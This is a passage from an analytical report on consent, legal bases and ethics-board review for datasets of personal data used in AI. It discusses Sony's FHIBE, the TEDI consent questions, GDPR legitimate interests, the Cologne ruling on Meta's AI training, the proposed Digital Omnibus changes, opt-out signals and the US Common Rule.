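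All the materials were in English. To take part, people had to answer two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly, and had two attempts. One sample question requires a synonym for "significant". Passing shows some command of English, but someone could pass and still misunderstand a clause about biometric data.

Xiang and colleagues also tried to keep vendors from pressuring people. They banned rewards for recruiting other participants and told vendors to offer only technical support during sign-up, in case other help rushed people. They accepted only adults. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that children's rights make it very complicated. Residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part either, probably because these states have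 some of the strictest US laws on biometric or consumer data. As a result, the dataset excludes some of the people with the strongest legal protection.

A photograph could show two people if both had signed. The team used an image generator to paint over anyone else in the frame, along with details such as licence plates, and then checked each picture by hand. About one picture in ten needed painting over. They preferred this to blurring faces because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone whose face is hidden. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which its developers had trained on images from LAION-5B, a dataset that includes photographs of people who were not asked for consent.

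Participants can withdraw by email or through the website for as long as the dataset is available and keep their pay. Sony commits to handling requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version without the person's pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. According to the form, withdrawal cannot affect software or publications that others have already derived from the data.

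Sony vetted its vendors on their ability to collect consent, but 44% of the images that met its requirements for quality and content failed later checks on the forms and the sender's identity. Vendors delivered 28,703 images, of which 21,835 met those requirements. The team rejected 5,855 of these because of problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the person who sent the picture was not the person in it, for example because the picture also appeared online or showed a landmark far from the stated location.

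Some doubtful images probably remain. The team randomly sampled 400 of the 2,017 people still in the dataset, searched for their pictures by hand, and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online, whom they then removed. If the rate is similar among the people they did not sample, several dozen more have pictures online. A match does not prove fraud, since people post their own photographs. But the published dataset may well include a few people who never agreed to be in it, and its makers could still truthfully report that they required consent from everyone.

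Xiang and colleagues suspect that paying well attracted some of the fraud. The median payment to image subjects was twelve times the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit. Generous pay also raises the question that the Kenyan court decided against Worldcoin, especially as 71.5% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income countries. But if Sony had paid less, it could have been accused of exploiting poor people. The better defence of FHIBE is that participants knew the risks beforehand and can withdraw without returning the money. This defence is incomplete, because someone who badly needs the money may sign whatever the form contains.

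The vendors' images for FHIBE cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and fixed costs such as legal services and quality checks came to about $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per published image, not counting the time of the project's 25 researchers, engineers and managers. GeoDE, a dataset of objects rather than people, cost $1.08 per image. At FHIBE's vendor price alone, five billion images would cost about $54 billion. FHIBE does not need that many images because, like Casual Conversations, it is for evaluation. Its terms forbid training except to detect or reduce bias.

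### Nine questions about consent

A rubric can record more about consent than whether it was given. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 143 questions about dataset documentation, includes nine about consent. The first is whether the document mentions that data subjects consented. The others are whether it describes the consent as voluntary, informed and meaningful, whether people can withdraw during collection and afterwards, whether withdrawal requests have a deadline, whether the makers removed people who had not consented, and whether the process suited the local context and culture.

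Each question has four possible answers: not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification. "No" means only that the documents do not mention what the question asks about. If a datasheet describes consent as voluntary, the answer is yes. If it also reproduces a message that participants received, the answer becomes yes with evidence. Hutiri and colleagues' scale does not assess whether people were really free to refuse, so an auditor would have to read the message and judge that separately.

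The nine questions cover the GDPR's conditions unevenly:

| GDPR condition | Closest consent question in TEDI |
|---|---|
| Freely given | Consent is voluntary |
| Specific | None |
| Informed | Consent is informed |
| Unambiguous | None |
| Provable | None, though the highest answer requires evidence or justification |
| As easy to withdraw as to give | Withdrawal during and after collection, with a deadline |
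| Explicit for special category data | None |

The most serious gap is the lack of a consent question about specific purposes. TEDI asks whether licences permit AI training, but only under ownership, and licences are granted by the copyright holder. Dollar Street could therefore score well on several consent questions even though its subjects were never told about AI.

FHIBE's documents would earn at least a yes on seven of the nine questions. The other two, on meaningful consent and local culture, would depend on whether the rater thinks an English-only form suits participants in 81 countries. Sony AI produced both FHIBE and TEDI, and several people worked on both, so the good fit is not surprising. Raters can also easily reduce the nine answers to one. When Hutiri and colleagues audited 114 datasets, they marked consent as covered if the documents satisfied any one of the nine questions.

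### Matching permission to use

Genomics researchers have a more precise way to record what people agreed to. The Data Use Ontology, a standard of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, is a vocabulary of codes for the permitted uses of a dataset. A main code states the broad permission, such as general research, health research or research on a named disease. Further codes add restrictions, such as limiting use to non-profit organisations or requiring ethics approval. Software can read the codes and compare them with a description of a proposed study.

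Suppose patients at a hospital allowed non-profit organisations with ethics approval to use their chest X-rays for research on lung disease. Three teams apply, all with ethics approval. A university wants to train a model to detect pneumonia, a company wants to train the same model, and another university wants to train a model to estimate a person's age.

| Condition on the dataset | University, pneumonia | Company, pneumonia | University, age |
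|---|---|---|---|
| Research on lung disease | Met | Met | Not met |
| Non-profit organisation | Met | Not met | Met |
| Ethics approval | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The software accepts pneumonia because it uses a separate disease vocabulary that classes pneumonia as a lung disease. Matching works in one direction only, so if patients had agreed only to research on pneumonia, the software would reject a study of lung disease in general.

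The ontology also has a code that prohibits general methods research, such as developing software or algorithms. If the hospital had attached this code, the university's pneumonia detector would probably fail as well. Someone would have to decide whether the university is studying pneumonia or developing an algorithm, and the patients may never have considered the difference.

The accuracy of the codes depends on how the consent form is interpreted. If a form mentions "medical research", whoever assigns the code has to decide whether that includes a commercial diagnostic tool. The codes also do not record whether consent was free or informed, so Worldcoin could have labelled its Kenyan iris scans accurately and still lost in court. FHIBE would need codes for AI uses that distinguish evaluation and bias reduction, which its participants consented to, from general training, which its terms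 forbid. Software could then reject a request to train a face recogniser on FHIBE, if the developer described the project honestly.

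## When training on personal data is lawful without consent

Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) repeats that none ranks above the others. A public university can sometimes rely on its task in the public interest. For a private developer, the realistic alternative to consent is usually legitimate interests.

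### The legitimate-interests test

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for the opinion in September 2024 because national authorities had no common position on AI training. The opinion applies a three-step test, and the controller must pass every step and document its reasoning.

It starts by naming an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The board's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraud. A company that collects faces in case they become useful would probably fail this step.

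The controller must then show that it needs personal data for this purpose. Training has to serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it, such as training a model without personal data. A developer who wants to recognise furniture, for example, would struggle to justify keeping the people in its pictures. The board also tells authorities to look closely at the amount of personal data. A developer of a face detector needs faces but might not need a hundred million of them.

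Finally, the controller weighs its interest against the data subjects' interests, which include keeping control of their data. The board considers how revealing the data are, how many people they cover, how the processing could affect those people, and whether any of them are children. Scraping counts heavily against a controller because it collects data indiscriminately and affects many people.

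Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. The board asks whether they published the data themselves, whether they have a relationship with the controller, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether they know that the data are online. A sentence about AI in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that they should have expected training.

A controller that would otherwise fail this balancing test can add safeguards, but they count only if they go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB suggests several:

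- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones
- waiting between collecting the data and training, so that people have time to exercise their rights
- letting anyone opt out beforehand without giving a reason
- erasing data on request even when the GDPR does not require it
- leaving out websites that are especially sensitive or that object to scraping

LAION's wish to give researchers a public dataset could well count as a legitimate interest. But the balancing test would probably go against LAION in Lapine's case, because she had no relationship with it and did not know the photographs were online. LAION might pass the test for a press photograph of a politician in the same dataset. A controller cannot assess five billion pictures one at a time, so its case depends largely on how well it filters out pictures like Lapine's before anyone trains on them.

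### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram from 27 May. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted AI training as a legitimate purpose. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, they found no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. They also decided that Meta's interests outweighed those of its users, who had known about the plan since the previous year and could object. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which found the ruling convincing, adds that Meta had introduced technical measures to de-identify the data while working with the Irish authority.

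The training was harder to justify for people who appear in other users' posts, because they could not make the posts private or object to the training. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court considered the interference with their rights relatively minor, especially given Meta's safeguards, and thought they were unlikely to suffer any specific disadvantage. It also gave weight to the EU's ambition to lead in AI, which it thought a ban would undermine.

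The ruling is much less helpful to someone who scrapes the web:

| | Facebook or Instagram user | Someone else in a user's post | Person in a LAION-5B picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the data | Usually the person | Another user | Often someone else |
| Relationship with the controller | Yes | Not necessarily | Usually none |
| Notice before training | Yes | Not about the post | No |
| Chance to object beforehand | Yes | No | No |

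Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, says the ruling offers important reference points for any company that trains on user or customer data. LAION has no users or customers to notify. It could argue that the people in its pictures are in the same position as the bystanders in Facebook posts, but Meta could point to safeguards that LAION lacked.

The ruling also carries limited authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records that the court made only a preliminary review in expedited proceedings, and that the parties could still bring a full case. In 2023, in another case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. The Cologne judges distinguished their case from that one partly because Meta had told its users about the processing.

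### Why faces and health details need more

Legitimate interests are not enough for special category data, because no exception in Article 9 lets a company rely only on weighing its own interests against other people's. Apart from explicit consent, the most relevant exceptions cover data that people have manifestly made public themselves and scientific research with a basis in EU or national law.

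The Cologne court relied on the exception for public data. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges reasoned that someone who posts about their own health on a public account must know that anyone can read it and that search engines may find it. This reasoning does not cover a user who posts about another person's illness. The court held, although it was not entirely sure, that the prohibition then applies only once that other person asks for the data to be removed.

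Its doubt was reasonable, because the Court of Justice had held in the 2023 case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception covers it. Almost any large scrape will contain such an item. If that rule applies without the Cologne court's qualification, few web datasets could be justified by legitimate interests alone.

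A developer who trains an image generator on ordinary portraits might rely on legitimate interests, but one who converts the same portraits into templates that identify people also needs an Article 9 exception. Posting a selfie does not make public the biometric template that can be extracted from it. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face recognition database from billions of scraped photographs without a legal basis or an Article 9 exception.

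Lapine's photographs would probably fail because she did not make the information in them public. They show her treatment as a patient, and someone else put them online.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The article was part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to EAIF (2026), companies would have to pass the usual balancing test, adopt stronger safeguards, minimise the data they use, and give people a right to object that companies could not override.

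The proposed Article 88 bis would let companies process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The member states rejected the article in April 2026, which Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the negotiating position they agreed in October restores it. The existing right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

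Critics think this removes most of the protection. noyb, a group that brings privacy cases across Europe, argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, had objected more cautiously to the Commission's version, arguing that people could read it as a presumption that large-scale reuse is lawful, which would marginalise consent.

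Cornelißen argues that the balancing test survives because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. That seems the better reading of the text as he describes it. But noyb has a good point about the right to object. The Commission proposed a right that companies could not override, whereas under Article 21 a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds.

The member states would also add a narrow exception for special category data. Companies could train on datasets that incidentally contain such data, but could not collect the data on purpose. A company that found sensitive data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception might help a company that had scraped a few clinical photographs by accident, but would not help one that set out to collect faces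 for a recognition system.

Another proposed article would affect medical datasets more. Under it, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and a separate key links the two, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The GDPR might therefore not apply to a company that buys coded X-rays, but it would still apply to the hospital that holds the key.

None of this is law in December 2026. The European Parliament expected to settle its own position in February 2027, after which negotiations can begin (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In early October, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The member states were also divided. According to Rudl, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, although noyb lists Germany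 as supporting it. On 19 November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*).

These proposals are separate from an amendment to the AI Act that also began as part of the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval in June, and the amendment has been in force since July. It postpones some of the AI Act's deadlines and bans apps that create fake nude images, but it does not contain Article 88 bis. Anyone who assesses a dataset today must still apply the existing GDPR.

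### Patients' data

Several countries let researchers and companies use health data without asking patients, even though these are the most sensitive data in most of these datasets. In the United States, HIPAA no longer protects health information once a hospital has de-identified it. The hospital can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and full-face photographs, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

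A hospital that wants to share identifiable records for research can ask an ethics board or a privacy board to waive the patients' authorisation. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers could not practically do the work without both the waiver and the records. The researchers also need a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as possible. A dataset released under such a waiver might receive a point for institutional approval but none for consent, even though the board decided that consent was unnecessary.

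An Australian case tested de-identification on a much larger scale. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies to train software that reads medical images. Annalise.ai was a joint venture between I-MED and the medical AI company Harrison.ai. Each study contained the images from one session, and many came with the radiologist's report. The privacy commissioner opened preliminary inquiries after the news site Crikey reported in September 2024 that patients had not been asked for consent.

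The commissioner closed her inquiries into I-MED in 2025 and published her reasons that August. I-MED had used software to find and remove identifying text, replaced patient numbers with codes and shifted dates, and Annalise.ai had agreed not to re-identify anyone. She was satisfied that the data were no longer personal information under Australian law, even though identifying details had slipped through in a small number of cases. Her decision not to investigate further is weaker than a formal ruling that I-MED complied. Still, the dataset would get zero for consent, which shows how far a score can diverge from a regulator's view.

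The same files might well be personal data in the EU. A hospital that keeps a key to the codes can still identify its patients, and some scans are distinctive enough for others to match them with records elsewhere. The GDPR test is whether identification is reasonably likely, so its result may differ from that of a check against a fixed list of 18 identifiers.

Under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, public bodies will issue permits to use health records for purposes that include training and testing AI. Patients will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that decision later. Permit holders will work in a secure environment and use anonymised data unless their purpose requires pseudonymised data. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

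Opting out will not stop work under permits issued before the opt-out, and member states may override an opt-out for certain public-interest purposes. A rubric based only on patient consent would not distinguish this scheme from data scraping, although the scheme has independent permits, access controls and an easy way to refuse.

### Consent in India and South Korea

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 comes closer to requiring consent in all cases. It allows processing only with consent or for a closed list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and certain employment purposes. The list has no general balancing test like the GDPR's, so a company cannot justify training by arguing that its interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses. Rules published in November 2025 gave organisations 18 months before most of the act's duties apply.

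However, the act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer could scrape someone's own public blog without consent, but would normally need consent if another person had posted the same information. Under the GDPR, using either post would require a legal basis. Indian law also exempts research that follows prescribed standards and does not lead to decisions about particular individuals. In India, a missing consent point is therefore stronger evidence of a breach when a dataset contains customer records than when it contains public posts.

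South Korea long relied mainly on consent but has relaxed its rules. Since 2020, organisations, including companies, have been able to use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent. In July 2024, its privacy regulator accepted in guidance that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on public personal data. The Korean test is worded more strictly than the European one, because the controller's interest must clearly override the data subject's rights. Sensitive data, including health data, generally still require separate consent or specific legal authority.

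### Objections and opt-out signals

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object when a controller uses their data on the basis of legitimate interests. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue. This right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent, which requires no reason. It also puts the burden on data subjects, who must first find out that someone has their data.

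Meta could notify its users through their accounts, but a scraper usually has no contact details for the people whose data it collects. The EDPB suggests that scrapers keep an opt-out list, which people would join by giving details that identify them on particular websites, ideally before collection begins. People would then have to give more information about themselves to each scraper they wanted to opt out of, and could only do so for scrapers they knew about.

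Website owners have more automatic ways to refuse. The best known is *robots.txt*, a file that specifies which parts of a site particular crawlers should avoid. *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, the 2025 audit of CommonPool, measured how often such refusals appear in that web dataset, which lists 12.8 billion links to captioned images. The auditors took samples of 12.8 million and 128 million entries and kept those with English captions. From these, they could still download 4.8 million and 47.7 million images respectively.

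In the larger sample, 1.22 million images had a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. The auditors estimate that the full dataset contains about 122 million such images. They also checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, which suggests a rate of 9% to 13%. LAION publishes watermark scores for LAION-5B, but at the usual threshold these detected only about half the watermarks in another hand-checked sample, and two out of three flagged images had no watermark.

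The auditors then read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images in the smaller sample. These domains supplied 2.1 million of the 4.8 million images, and about 60% of those 2.1 million came from domains that prohibit scraping. That is at least a quarter of the whole sample. The true share could be much higher, since nobody checked the terms of the other domains.

The robots.txt files from these domains reveal a different problem:

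| Crawler named in the file | Images from sites that name it | Share from sites that block it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | 100.0% |
| Any crawler (wildcard) | 475,139 | 3.9% |

Sites that name an AI company's crawler in robots.txt nearly always block it, but few block all crawlers, presumably because they want search engines to find them. A developer who downloads CommonPool does not use any of these crawler names by default, so the blocks have no effect. Common Crawl respects robots.txt when it archives a page, so the many sites that now block its crawler, CCBot, probably added the rule after they were archived, but CommonPool still links to them.

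Even a careful developer would struggle to respect the owners' wishes. CommonPool gives the address of each image file but not of the page it appeared on. Over a quarter of the images from the top 50 domains sit on content delivery networks, which store files for other companies' websites, and a developer can learn little from these networks' terms about what the original site allows. The auditors recommend publishing page addresses and creating a common signal for owners' wishes about AI training. They favour opt-in consent because many owners do not know about scraping for AI.

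None of these signals would have helped Lapine, who could not have edited the robots.txt file of the site that hosted her photographs.

Copyright opt-outs also come under a different law. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court dismissed a photographer's claim against LAION over one of his pictures. The case concerned copyright exceptions for text and data mining, so LAION's success does not establish that it had a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the personal data of people in its images.

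### Why consent is still a useful criterion

The ethical case for asking about consent is independent of these rules. The Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons gives people a say in what others do with them. A company can pass the legitimate-interests test without asking anyone, and most people in a scraped dataset will never learn that it did. A buyer who cares about this principle has good reason to prefer a dataset like Casual Conversations over a scraped one, even if a court would accept both.

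Consent is also easier for an outside rater to check than legitimate interests. The rater can read a consent form and see whether it mentions AI training. To check legitimate interests, the rater needs the controller's assessment, which controllers often keep private, and must then judge whether a court would agree with it. The EDPB counts publishing the assessment in the controller's favour, so a rubric could reasonably ask for it, but a published assessment may still be wrong.

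Valid consent usually lowers legal risk too, especially for a dataset that developers in several countries will use. Explicit consent can satisfy Article 9, but legitimate interests cannot, and consent fits India's law better than a European balancing test. A controller with good consent forms also depends less on whether other courts follow the Cologne ruling or whether the Omnibus passes.

Relying on consent has less of an advantage than it seems, because people can withdraw consent at any time, and a controller whose consent turns out to be invalid cannot simply switch to legitimate interests afterwards. A company with a poor consent form may be in a worse legal position than one that relied on legitimate interests from the start and gave everyone a real chance to object. Under the three-point score, the company with the poor form would still get the point.

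A rubric could avoid this by recording consent and legal basis separately. It would show that Meta trained on personal data without consent, relied on legitimate interests, and won a preliminary ruling. It would also show that a scraped face recognition dataset with no stated Article 9 exception lacks consent and has a serious legal problem.

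## What ethics boards review and what they leave out

A dataset earns the approval point in the three-point score if its makers state that an ethics board approved the collection. In the United States, the board follows the Common Rule and often must first decide whether the rule applies to the dataset.

Suppose a university laboratory with a National Science Foundation grant wants to build a dataset for recognising people by how they walk. It plans to film 500 volunteers in a corridor and add 50,000 clips of pedestrians from public websites.

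### From proposal to decision

The rule covers only research. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The laboratory's project fits this definition. A company that films people only to improve its own door cameras may fall outside it. In *Beginners Guide to Biometric and Forensic Science Human Subjects Research Protections*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Chapman, Hicklin and Taylor (2023) call the intention to add to general knowledge a key factor. They also warn that researchers cannot avoid the definition by deciding not to publish.

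The research must also involve human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. The 500 volunteers qualify because the laboratory deals with them directly. The pedestrians qualify only if the clips contain private information. Under the rule, this means either behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording, or information they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay private. Footage of someone walking down a busy street is neither, so the board could decide that the volunteers are human subjects and the pedestrians are not.

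The University of Washington did not review LAION-5B because the data was public and the project involved no intervention. These reasons match the two halves of this definition, under which review depends more on contact with people than on how many people are pictured or how sensitive the pictures are. Zhao and colleagues obtained IRB approval to interview 30 dataset curators about their work, while LAION's team could collect links to five billion images without a review.

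The Common Rule covers private information only if it is identifiable, meaning that the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. When federal agencies first published the rule in 1991, few researchers could have identified a stranger from their face. Face search engines have made this much easier. The current text requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and to ask experts which technologies can make other data identifiable.

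Even research with human subjects may be exempt from most of the rule. Two of the eight exempt categories are especially relevant to datasets. The first covers observation of public behaviour, including video recording, if at least one of three conditions is met: the recordings do not readily identify anyone, disclosure could not reasonably harm the people in them, or a board carries out a limited review of privacy and confidentiality. The second covers *secondary research*, which reuses information collected for another purpose. This research is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it without identifiers, does not contact the people and does not try to re-identify them.

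The exemption for public information could cover even Lapine's photographs. The rule gives a medical record as an example of private information, so she might count as a human subject if a researcher could readily identify her. But the exemption, as worded, applies to publicly available private information regardless of who made it public. European and Indian law are stricter, because their exceptions for public data apply only if the person published the information themselves.

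The condition about contact also gives dataset makers who want to avoid paperwork a reason not to ask for permission. A researcher who strips names from existing records and never contacts the people in them may qualify for an exemption. If the same researcher writes to ask for permission, that exemption no longer applies, and the project may need a full review.

Researchers should not decide for themselves that they are exempt from ethics review. According to Chapman and colleagues, a representative of the board has to make that decision, and a tight deadline or budget does not justify an exemption.

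### Review and waiver

If the laboratory's filming is not exempt, it may still qualify for expedited review, which is available for listed types of research that pose no more than minimal risk. The board's chair or another experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only a full meeting can reject one. A full board has at least five members, including a scientist, a person whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no other connection to the institution. Either a full board or a single member may therefore have reviewed a project described as "IRB approved".

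Following the Belmont Report, reviewers check for informed consent, acceptable risks and a fair choice of subjects. Where appropriate, they also check the arrangements for privacy and confidentiality.

The board can waive consent. Suppose the laboratory also wants to reuse old security footage from a hospital corridor and cannot trace the people in it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), before waiving consent the board must find that the research poses no more than minimal risk, that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and that the research is not practicable without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations.

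That standard is easier to apply to a blood test than to a dataset. The footage might pose very little risk on a locked laboratory computer. If the laboratory publishes it, the risk depends on whether strangers run face recognition on it, perhaps years later. A board told only about the analysis could reasonably grant a waiver it would refuse if it knew about the release.

### What an approval letter covers

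The Common Rule defines IRB approval as a decision that research may go ahead at an institution, within the limits set by the board and by other institutional and federal requirements. The approval therefore covers a particular study, and a dataset that leaves the institution can easily stay in use beyond that study's limits.

Chapman and colleagues describe a study whose researchers could reuse the data only within their own organisation and could not redistribute the whole set. They could publish data from some subjects. A second group had agreed to be asked about publication, but many others did not want to be contacted, so their data could not be published. The guide recommends asking for agreement to take part separately from agreement to release the data, because people who are happy to help one laboratory may not want their data to go to others. A rater who sees only that a board approved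 the study cannot tell which kind of release the board allowed.

Researchers must follow the approved plan and ask the board before they change it, unless they have to act at once to protect a subject. Chapman and colleagues list unapproved changes among the most common incidents, and warn that such changes can lead to fines or suspension. The board can also withdraw its approval later. But unless it decides otherwise, the board does not have to review a study every year if the study qualifies for expedited review or if only data analysis remains. The board may therefore stop reviewing a study at about the time that other people start downloading its data.

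The DukeMTMC dataset departed far from its ethics approval. In 2014, researchers at Duke University recorded more than 2,000 people on campus with eight cameras, each capturing 85 minutes of video. They published the footage in 2016 to help others develop software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Researchers around the world used it, including some at companies that sell surveillance technology.

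Duke's ethics board had approved the study. After journalists and the artist Adam Harvey drew attention to the dataset in 2019, a university spokesman said the researchers had departed significantly from the approved plan by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by letting anyone download the data instead of restricting access. Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible, apologised and took the dataset down, though copies remained in use.

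A rater who had seen the board's approval in 2016 would have given DukeMTMC the point for ethics approval. Anyone with the approved plan could have found both departures from it by checking the dataset's website, but such plans are rarely public. The case is evidence against giving credit for an approval without checking what it allowed. It is much weaker evidence against ethics review itself, because the board's conditions would have prevented much of the harm if the researchers had followed them.

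In a more recent British case, two bodies disagreed about whether the approval was sufficient. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training Foresight, their model for predicting patients' future health events, on de-identified National Health Service (NHS) records from about 57 million people in England. NHS England had approved the project for research related to COVID-19, and the records stayed in its secure computing environment.

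Family doctors had supplied some of the records for pandemic research, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had consulted it about using them to train an AI model. NHS England paused the work while it looked into the complaint. The developers could truthfully have said that the project had approval, but the doctors could still reasonably have argued that predicting all kinds of illness went beyond the purpose they had shared the records for.

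### Company research and public data

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it does not cover most privately funded company research. Chapman and colleagues note that private funders may have less strict requirements, although companies must still follow their own policies and other applicable laws. Some companies follow the Common Rule voluntarily.

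In 2012, Facebook tested whether moods spread through its site by changing how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of about 689,000 users. Researchers at Cornell University helped to design the study and analyse the results. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project was outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Similarly, a company can collect an AI dataset and then hand it to academics, whose ethics board considers only what the academics do.

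Even within one university, two datasets could both have valid ethics approval under different criteria. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, updated in August 2026, applies the federal criteria in full to federally supported or regulated research. The board may adapt those criteria for minimal-risk research that is neither federally supported nor federally regulated.

More datasets may soon be exempt from full review. HHS is considering changes to the Common Rule that would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and make it easier to approve trivial changes to a study's plan. *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the department acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. As of early October 2026, the department had not published the full wording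 of the new exemptions, so it is not yet clear which datasets they would cover. If they cover dataset research, fewer dataset makers will be able to report ethics approval, even if they treat people the same way as before.

### Harms to people outside the study

Under the Common Rule, a board weighing risks and benefits should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The board reviewing the walking dataset should ask whether a leak could embarrass or endanger the volunteers, but it should not reject the study because a government might use the resulting software to follow protesters.

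There are good reasons for ethics boards not to review how research will be used. Their members are seldom experts on policing or foreign policy, and they could block research because they dislike its political implications. Nobody can reliably predict how others will use a scientific result. But the makers of a training dataset usually know at least one intended application, because they choose the pictures and labels to suit it. A board that ignores this application may overlook the dataset's most harmful effect.

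The limit is less clear for harms to the subjects themselves. If someone uses software built from the published clips to recognise a volunteer in a crowd, the release has harmed a subject of the study, and a board could reasonably count that among the risks of the research. If the software recognises a stranger who was never in the dataset, the harm clearly comes from a later application.

Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with a separate Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to participating grant programmes must describe the risks their work poses to society and how they will reduce them. They receive no money until they have completed the review with a panel of academics from several disciplines. In an evaluation of its first year with an AI grant programme, 58% of the researchers surveyed felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small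 and measured opinions rather than harms avoided, but it suggests that reviewers can affect a design if they see it early enough.

### Four situations and one point

A dataset without the approval point may have reached that result in several ways:

| Situation | What happened | Point under the three-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | A board reviewed the study and allowed it | Yes, if the makers say so publicly |
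| Exempt | An office found human subjects but decided that an exemption applied | Unclear |
| Not human-subjects research | An office decided that the rule did not apply | Probably not |
| Never submitted | Nobody independent considered the project | No |

Mittal and colleagues ask for institutional approval, but an exemption is, strictly, a finding that the study does not need approval. Some raters might still award the point, since dataset makers often mention exemptions alongside approvals. LAION belongs in the third row. Its team deserves some credit for asking, but the answer was about the scope of an American rule and does not show that anyone judged the collection acceptable.

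It is unclear how often dataset makers report ethics approval. The audit of 60 datasets gives only an upper limit, because its published table lists each dataset's total compliance score without breaking it down. Thirty-one datasets scored 0, and UTKFace earned its only point for erasure. At most 28 datasets (47%) can have earned the point for approval, and the true number could be much lower.

The rate seems to be lower still in language research. Boaz Shmueli and colleagues surveyed 703 papers that used crowd workers, published at major natural language processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, and found that only about 2% mentioned review by an ethics board. Many of the workers only labelled text, which often does not make them human subjects, and some researchers may have had approval without reporting it. Because papers so rarely mentioned review, a missing statement is poor evidence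 that a particular team avoided it.

### Ethics review and data protection impact assessments

Ethics approval does not establish compliance with the GDPR. The Common Rule does not affect foreign laws, and Chapman and colleagues note that US researchers may also have to follow the GDPR if their subjects live in the EU. They add that a waiver of consent does not release researchers from other privacy rules. If a board waives consent for the hospital footage, a European controller still needs a legal basis for processing it.

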